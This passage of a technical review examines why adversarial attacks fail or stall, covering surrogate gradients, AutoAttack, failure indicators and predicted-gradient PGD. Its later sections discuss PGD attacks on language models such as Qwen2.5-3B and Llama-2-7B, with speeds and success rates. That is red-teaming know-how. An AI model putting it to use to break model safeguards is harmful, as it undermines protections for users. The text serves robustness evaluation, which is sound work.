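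The attacker has to choose a surrogate too, and the choice can determine whether an attack starts. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a neuron's potential is 0.6. If the surrogate slope is nonzero only within 0.25 of the threshold, the gradient through this neuron is zero. A signed attack then leaves inputs that affect the loss only through this neuron unchanged, however many steps it takes. If the slope is nonzero within 0.5 of the threshold, the gradient through the neuron can be nonzero. If each step raises the potential by 0.1, the neuron spikes after four steps.

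*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attackers commonly reuse the surrogate from training, which can make a network look more robust than it is. Its evaluation runs ten PGD steps with each of several surrogates and counts the attack as successful if any run succeeds. The paper reports that this makes attacks much more effective. But an attack with five surrogates also gets five attempts, and restarts strengthen PGD even with exact gradients. A comparison with five random restarts using one surrogate would separate the effect of the new gradients from that of the extra attempts.

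The choice of surrogate matters especially when a defence changes the quantities the surrogate depends on. *MPD-SGR* (2025) trains spiking networks so that fewer membrane potentials fall in the range where the surrogate provides a gradient, and it presents a theoretical link between smaller surrogate gradients and lower vulnerability. Potentials further from the threshold may provide real protection, because a small change to the input is less likely to cause or prevent a spike. But they also give an attacker who uses the same surrogate less gradient to follow. Repeating the attack with a wider surrogate would help distinguish these effects.

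A network can have this property without any deliberate defence. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found that undefended SEW-ResNets, a type of spiking image classifier, were about as robust as several leading defences, while a related design was not. It investigates sparse gradients, which have many zero entries, as the cause. Sparse gradients are a sign of robustness if the network is insensitive to the pixels where the gradient is zero. But the zeros may instead come from the surrogate gradient, which would make the attack weak. That error is likely to persist because every step uses the same surrogate.

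### How much of the fall comes from the gradient

The DiffPure results allow a rough comparison between the effects of gradient quality and choice of attack. Of the four figures below, all for CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, two use adjoint gradients and two use the 20-step shortened process.

| Gradient | AutoAttack | PGD, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint | 70.6% | 74.4% |
| Shortened | 63.6% | 46.8% |

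Replacing adjoint gradients with the better, shortened ones lowers accuracy by 7.0 points under AutoAttack and by 27.5 under PGD. The choice of attack also matters. PGD is 3.7 points weaker than AutoAttack with adjoint gradients, but 16.8 points stronger with shortened gradients. Comparing only the original accuracy of 70.6% with the revised 46.8% therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from each change. The original figure comes from Nie and colleagues and the other three accuracies from Lee and Kim, so small differences between the two set-ups may also contribute.

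Lee and Kim's table doesn't establish that gradient error accumulates over an attack's steps. PGD, which they ran for 200 steps, benefited much more from the better gradient than AutoAttack, which they ran for 100. Accumulating error would produce this pattern, but the two attacks also choose their steps differently, and AutoAttack uses more than one loss. A persistent error that doesn't grow could produce the same pattern, because doubling the number of steps wouldn't help an attack that had already reached its plateau. Lee and Kim's other PGD results on DiffPure do isolate the effect of the gradient, but they all use 200 steps, so they can't show whether the harm was already present after ten.

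## Finding out why more steps stop helping

An attack can stop improving even when every gradient is exact. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, attacked three small image classifiers with exact gradients, and the loss levelled off before step 20 on all three. A flat success-versus-steps curve is therefore evidence of gradient error only after an evaluator has ruled out other causes.

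### Plateaus that exact gradients also produce

The attack may have reached a maximum. In a box, that means each coordinate either has a gradient of zero or is at the limit towards which its gradient points. To check this, let g be the exact gradient and rᵢ the distance coordinate i can still move in the direction of gᵢ's sign. Then

G = |g₁|r₁ + … + |g_d|r_d

is the most the loss could still rise if it were linear. In the two-coordinate example from the first section, the exact attack is at (0.10, 0.00) after two steps, where the gradient is (2, −1). The first coordinate has no room left and the second can move by 0.10, so G is 0.10. Two steps later, at (0.10, −0.10), the gradient is (4, −1), neither coordinate has room, and G is zero. There could still be a higher maximum elsewhere in the box, which random restarts might find.

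If the step is too long, the attack moves in the right direction but overshoots. Suppose the loss is −(x − 0.03)², which is highest at x = 0.03, and the attack starts at 0. A step of 0.10 goes past the maximum and ends at a lower loss than at the start. The evaluator can test for this by repeating the step at half and a quarter of its length and computing the true loss each time. Here both shorter steps raise the loss, so the original step was too long. If even a very short step lowers the loss, the direction is wrong.

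Oscillation is harder to see. With steps of 0.02 on the same loss, the attack goes from 0 to 0.02, then alternates between 0.04 and 0.02. The loss is equal at those two points, so its curve is flat, as it would be at a maximum. Oscillation can be detected from the positions, because consecutive points are a full step apart but points two steps apart coincide. Halving the step at 0.02 takes the attack to the maximum.

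Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) found in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* that long steps cause a further problem in networks with ReLU and max-pooling layers. Max pooling passes on only the largest value in each group. In one small CIFAR-10 network, an FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.7% of the ReLU neurons on or off and changed which value was largest in 20.6% of the pooling groups. The gradient was correct for the neurons active at the start of the step, but a different set was active at the end. Using smooth substitutes on the backward pass lowered a street-number classifier's accuracy under FGSM from 49.7% to 39.7%. Part of that drop may come from giving the attack a second attempt at the images that survived the first. Under PGD, which takes shorter steps, accuracy fell only from 4.1% to 3.8%.

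A saturated loss stops an attack through the rounding errors described earlier. When this happens, the loss is very close to zero on the inputs the attack fails to get misclassified, and many gradient entries are exactly zero. Changing only the loss should restart the attack. For one ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Lee and Chandrakasan made PGD aim for the second most likely class on the images that were still classified correctly after the first attack, and accuracy fell from 6.3% to 0.1%. Saturation can also distort comparisons between models. A network 16 times as wide as another seemed 10.1 percentage points more robust, but the difference shrank to 0.4 points after Lee and Chandrakasan corrected for saturation and neuron switching.

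Finally, the attack may find an adversarial example and then lose it. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returned the last point even if an earlier one had fooled the model. In the original test of k-Winners-Take-All, the attack lost an adversarial example this way on 23% of the images. Scoring every point along the path reveals the problem, because the share of inputs that the attack has broken at least once can't fall during a run.

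### AutoAttack's rule for the step size

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack partly to avoid these failures. Its version of PGD, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole box, and shortens them according to progress. In a 100-step run, it reviews the step size after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. It halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

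- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
- The best loss hasn't improved since the last review, and the step size didn't change at that review.

After each halving of the step size, the attack restarts from the point with the highest loss so far. The smaller steps address overshooting and oscillation, and keeping the best point prevents the attack from losing progress.

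To test the rule, Croce and Hein attacked robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 models using PGD with momentum, running 1,000 iterations at each of seven fixed step sizes. At every step size, the runs tended to level off at a lower loss than Auto-PGD reached. Their plateaus were therefore not maxima, even though every gradient was exact. Croce and Hein conclude that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

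AutoAttack also uses a loss that saturation affects less:

DLR = −(z_y − z_other)/(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the correct class's logit, z_other is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so larger logits alone don't weaken the attack. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.5% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.5% with DLR. The DLR attack had five restarts and the cross-entropy attack had none, but restarts alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

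### What failure indicators miss

Pintor and colleagues turned six failures into automatic checks, with a suggested repair for each:

| Failure | How the check detects it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | BPDA |
| Unstable loss | The loss changes by at least 10% on average at random points within a distance of 0.001 | Average over random nearby points |
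| Lost success | An earlier point fools the model but the last doesn't | Return the best point |
| Unfinished attack | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the best loss | More steps or longer ones |
| Failed transfer | The result fools a stand-in model but not the target | Attack the complete defence |
| Unreachable error | The attack fails even with no perturbation limit | Change the loss |

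Before running the attack, the evaluator checks a few inputs for missing gradients and an unstable loss. The next three checks come after the attack, and the check without a perturbation limit is for attacks that still fail. On seven defences whose original tests had reported 32% to 95% robust accuracy, repairing the attacks reduced accuracy to 9% or less, measured on 100 inputs per defence. One of the original attacks had used only ten steps, and the check showed that it was unfinished on every image. Increasing the number of steps to 100 reduced accuracy from 48% to 0%.

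None of these checks measures how accurate a gradient is. A predicted gradient with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to the true gradient isn't zero, and the true loss near the input may be smooth. Once the attack stalls, its best loss stops improving, so it passes the check for unfinished attacks. The transfer check comes closest, but it needs a stand-in model that the attack can fool. A gradient predictor doesn't provide one, and its output need not be the gradient of any function. Pintor and colleagues warn that passing every check doesn't prove a model robust.

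### Reading an attack step by step

Durgule's study is a useful example of what a step-by-step record can reveal. Durgule tested three small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. One was trained normally, and the other two were trained partly on PGD examples with max-norm limits of 0.1 and 0.2. For 3,000 correctly classified images per model, Durgule recorded the loss at each of 20 steps, the cosine similarity between successive gradients, and the first step at which the model misclassified the image.

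The study concludes that loss curves don't reliably distinguish levels of robustness, but it compares losses and accuracies from attacks with different limits. The two robust models ended with average losses of 0.388 and 0.440 under attacks with a limit of 0.1, while their robust accuracies of 8.4% and 68.2% come from attacks with a limit of 0.2. At 0.1, the accuracies were 73.0% and 75.3%, so similar loss curves are to be expected.

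Durgule also finds that the step of first failure clearly separates the models. This finding needs caution too, because the plotted attacks again used a limit of 0.1. Dividing robust accuracy by accuracy on unaltered images suggests that about 85% of the first model's correctly classified images survived the attacks, and 89% of the second's, so the two distributions must overlap heavily.

The gradient measurements are more useful. At the first step, the average cosine between successive gradients was 0.76 for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. Durgule used only exact gradients, so a sharp change in direction isn't a sign of gradient error. Conversely, a predictor that returned the same wrong direction at every step would have a cosine of 1. To measure error, an evaluator has to compare approximate and exact gradients at the same point. The study can't show how approximate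 gradients behave, and it covered only one small architecture and one dataset.

### A test for compounding

The following procedure combines these checks with a direct measurement of gradient error. It requires a sample of inputs for which the evaluator can compute exact gradients, and both attacks should start from the same points.

1. Record the cheap gradient, the exact gradient and the true loss at every point that either attack visits. If the cheap gradient gets worse only along the cheap attack's path, earlier errors are probably responsible. If it gets worse along both paths, moving away from the original input may be enough to cause the decline. Accuracy should also be computed separately for the coordinates that can still move, since clipping hides errors in the others.
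2. Compare the errors at successive steps. Scale both gradients to length 1 and subtract one from the other to get an error vector. A cosine near 1 between successive error vectors indicates persistent error, and a cosine near 0 suggests independent error.
3. Continue each stalled attack with exact gradients. A coordinate at the wrong limit has to cross the whole box, so allow at least 2ε/α steps. If the loss rises substantially, gradient error was holding the attack back. If it doesn't, test for a maximum, a saturated loss or an oversized step.
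4. Switch from cheap to exact gradients halfway through, and from exact to cheap in a separate run.
5. Tune the step size separately for each gradient source and each number of steps, not only at five steps as Ciosek and colleagues did.
6. Score each run at its last point and at its point of highest true loss. If only the last point is poor, the attack found something better and lost it.

The linear example from the theory section shows what switching between approximate and exact gradients halfway could reveal. Each step is ε/5 long, and 60% of the approximate gradients' signs are correct. The table gives the gain after ten steps as a share of the exact attack's gain. The last two rows assume independent errors, with sign agreement falling to 50% in the second half. In the "earlier errors" row, agreement falls only if the first half used approximate gradients.

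| Type of error | Cheap throughout | Cheap, then exact | Exact, then cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Independent | 33.9% | 89.8% | 81.5% |
| Growing because of earlier errors | 16.9% | 89.8% | 81.5% |
| Growing with the number of steps | 16.9% | 89.8% | 72.5% |

Starting with exact gradients distinguishes the two kinds of growing error. Using them for the first half of the steps prevents the decline if earlier errors cause it, but if the decline comes simply from taking more steps, the later approximate gradients will still be poor. Real losses are curved, so the percentages would differ, and an evaluator should also check the recorded gradient accuracy in the second half.

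This test is quick to run on a small sample. At ten steps each, the exact attack, the approximate attack and the two switched runs together need about 30 exact gradients per input. At the 6.3 gradients per second that Ciosek and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-3B, 100 inputs would take about eight minutes. Tuning the step size, running stalled attacks for more steps and judging the model's responses would take additional time.

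### Matching the remedy to the error

Occasional exact gradients do little to offset a persistent error if the attack uses each one for only one step. In the linear example, if every third step is exact, the coordinates with persistently wrong signs move two steps the wrong way for each step back, so the gain stays between 20% and 28% in the long run. Alternating exact and inexact steps raises it to between 52% and 60%.

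A better use of an exact gradient might be to store its difference from the approximate one and add that difference to later approximate gradients. This would remove an error that stayed the same from step to step, but if the errors were independent, it would add an old error to each new one and make the total error larger. No experiment in the earlier sections tested this correction.

Refitting on visited states addresses error that grows because the inputs have become unlike the training data. It can't supply information that the predictor never receives, such as the target reply in a language-model attack. Ciosek and colleagues came closest to testing refitting in their token search, where they collected 2,080 states and added seven random variations of each, for 16,640 training examples. They collected these states by following exact gradients, as they did for their PGD predictor. Refitting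 on the attack's own states remains untested for PGD with predicted gradients.

Selecting steps by true loss protects against harmful ones, whether growing error or an unlucky random error causes them, but it doesn't provide a better direction. If a predictor makes a single proposal and the attack rejects it, a persistent error may produce the same proposal again. The token search avoided this problem by testing many candidates at each update, but its success doesn't show how much selection alone would help PGD.

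Checking the true loss also uses up much of the time that predicted gradients save, because each check requires a complete forward pass. If a complete pass takes half as long as an exact gradient, ten checks on Qwen2.5-3B would take about 0.8 seconds per prompt, reducing the attack's speed from 7.7 prompts per second to about 1.3, only twice the speed of exact PGD-10. Checking fewer points would keep more of the speed but might miss the best one. Auto-PGD's step-size rule would slow the attack in the same way, since it uses the true loss at every step.

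For independent errors, the remedies from the theory section still apply: more and shorter steps, or averaging gradients before taking the sign.

### What screening saves

An evaluator could combine a fast attack with a strong one by running predicted-gradient PGD first, then exact PGD only on the inputs where the first attack fails. The Qwen2.5-3B figures allow an estimate for 1,000 prompts.

Predicted PGD-10 processes 7.7 prompts per second, so the first pass over 1,000 prompts takes 130 seconds. It succeeds on 18.7% of them, which leaves 813. Exact PGD-10 processes 0.6 prompts per second, so it takes 1,355 seconds on those 813. The total is 1,485 seconds, 11% less than the 1,667 seconds exact PGD-10 takes on all 1,000 prompts.

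Training the predictor roughly cancels this saving. If training takes the 159 to 260 seconds that Ciosek and colleagues measured for their one-step attack, the net effect ranges from saving 23 seconds to adding 78. The predictor would make up for its training time after about 880 to 1,430 prompts, provided the model and the kind of prompt stayed the same.

A single step is a better screen. The following estimates use the same timings and success rates, leaving out predictor training:

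| First attack | Time for first attack | Prompts left | Time for exact PGD-10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 s | 1,000 | 1,667 s | 1,667 s |
| Predicted PGD-10 | 130 s | 813 | 1,355 s | 1,485 s |
| Predicted FGSM, random start | 14 s | 864 | 1,440 s | 1,454 s |
| Exact FGSM | 159 s | 755 | 1,258 s | 1,417 s |

Exact FGSM saves the most time in this comparison and needs no predictor. Predicted FGSM removes fewer prompts than predicted PGD-10, but it runs so quickly that its total time is slightly lower.

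These estimates assume that success rates from 294 prompts hold for 1,000 new ones, and that the surviving prompts take no longer to attack than the others. The predicted attack's success rate has a 95% interval of 14.3% to 23.1%, and over that range alone the saving varies from 108 to 255 seconds. The exact attack's speed is also rounded.

The timings cover only the computation of the perturbations. Their largest omission is the time needed to generate and judge responses. To find out which prompts survived the first pass, the evaluator has to generate and judge a response to every prompt, then do so again for the 813 that go through the exact attack. This requires 813 more responses than exact PGD alone. If each extra response takes more than about 0.22 seconds, the time saving disappears even if the predictor is already trained.

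Screening with ten predicted steps saves attack time only if its success rate exceeds the ratio of the exact attack's speed to the predicted attack's speed. For Qwen2.5-3B, that ratio is about 8%, well below the 18.7% success rate. The ratio is also about 8% for Qwen3-4B, but the predicted attack succeeds on only 3.9% of prompts, so screening would waste time. For Llama-2-7B, both figures are about 15%, so screening would save almost no time before training.

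Using the predicted attack alone would be far faster, but 813 of 1,000 prompts (81%) would appear to resist, compared with 279 (28%) under exact PGD-10. With screening, a prompt counts as resistant only if both attacks fail, so the final figure should be 28% or lower, assuming the exact attack performs as it did before.

### Speed and strength

A successful attack proves that an input is vulnerable, no matter how inaccurate the gradients were, but a failure may only mean that a better attack was needed. Speed therefore matters most when the goal is to collect successful attacks, for example when a researcher wants many adversarial examples to study.

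Even then, taking more predicted steps can be counterproductive. On Qwen2.5-3B, predicted FGSM produced 8.49 successes per second and predicted PGD-10 only 1.43. The successes will probably also include too many easy prompts for adversarial training, which needs examples near the limits of what the model can resist.

A claim about robustness depends on the inputs that the attack fails to break, so it requires the strongest attack the evaluator can run. The evaluator can use predicted gradients to remove the easy inputs first, but the remaining inputs still need exact gradients. Choosing between models also requires exact gradients, because an attack with approximate gradients may rank the models by how well those gradients work on each one instead of by robustness.

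Benchmarks usually fix the number of steps instead of the computing time. AutoAttack gives each run of its gradient-based attacks 100 iterations and its one gradient-free attack 5,000 queries. Croce and Hein tested it on 49 models without random components and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points for 13. Fixing the number of steps is reasonable when each step takes one forward and one backward pass, but it is a poor way to compare exact gradients with predicted ones, because a step with predicted gradients takes about a twelfth of the time on Qwen2.5-3B.

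Lee and Chandrakasan instead compared attacks that used the same number of backward passes. They tested a network that kept 7.1% accuracy after five PGD steps but less than 0.1% after 100. Using two of the five backward passes to choose a better starting point reduced accuracy to 3.6%. Counting backward passes is a fair way to compare exact-gradient attacks, but predicted gradients need no backward pass during the attack, so the count would leave out the computation used to predict them.

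Running time avoids that problem if the comparison also includes predictor training. Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, report robust accuracy and attack time side by side, measured on one GPU. Their attacks on a CIFAR-10 model all used exact gradients and 100 steps:

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 70.28% | 272 s |
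| DLR loss | 68.23% | 276 s |
| Combination of losses | 67.44% | 275 s |
| Targeted DLR loss | 67.29% | 1,938 s |

The combined attack came within 0.15 points of the targeted attack in a seventh of the time. It improved on cross-entropy by changing the loss, while gradient accuracy and the number of steps stayed the same.

There doesn't seem to be an agreed standard for comparing attacks that use equal amounts of computation. A useful comparison would plot robust accuracy against total time on the same hardware, with step sizes tuned separately for each attack and the same rule for choosing the final point. If an attack uses predicted gradients, the comparison would also state how many inputs the predictor's training time is spread across.
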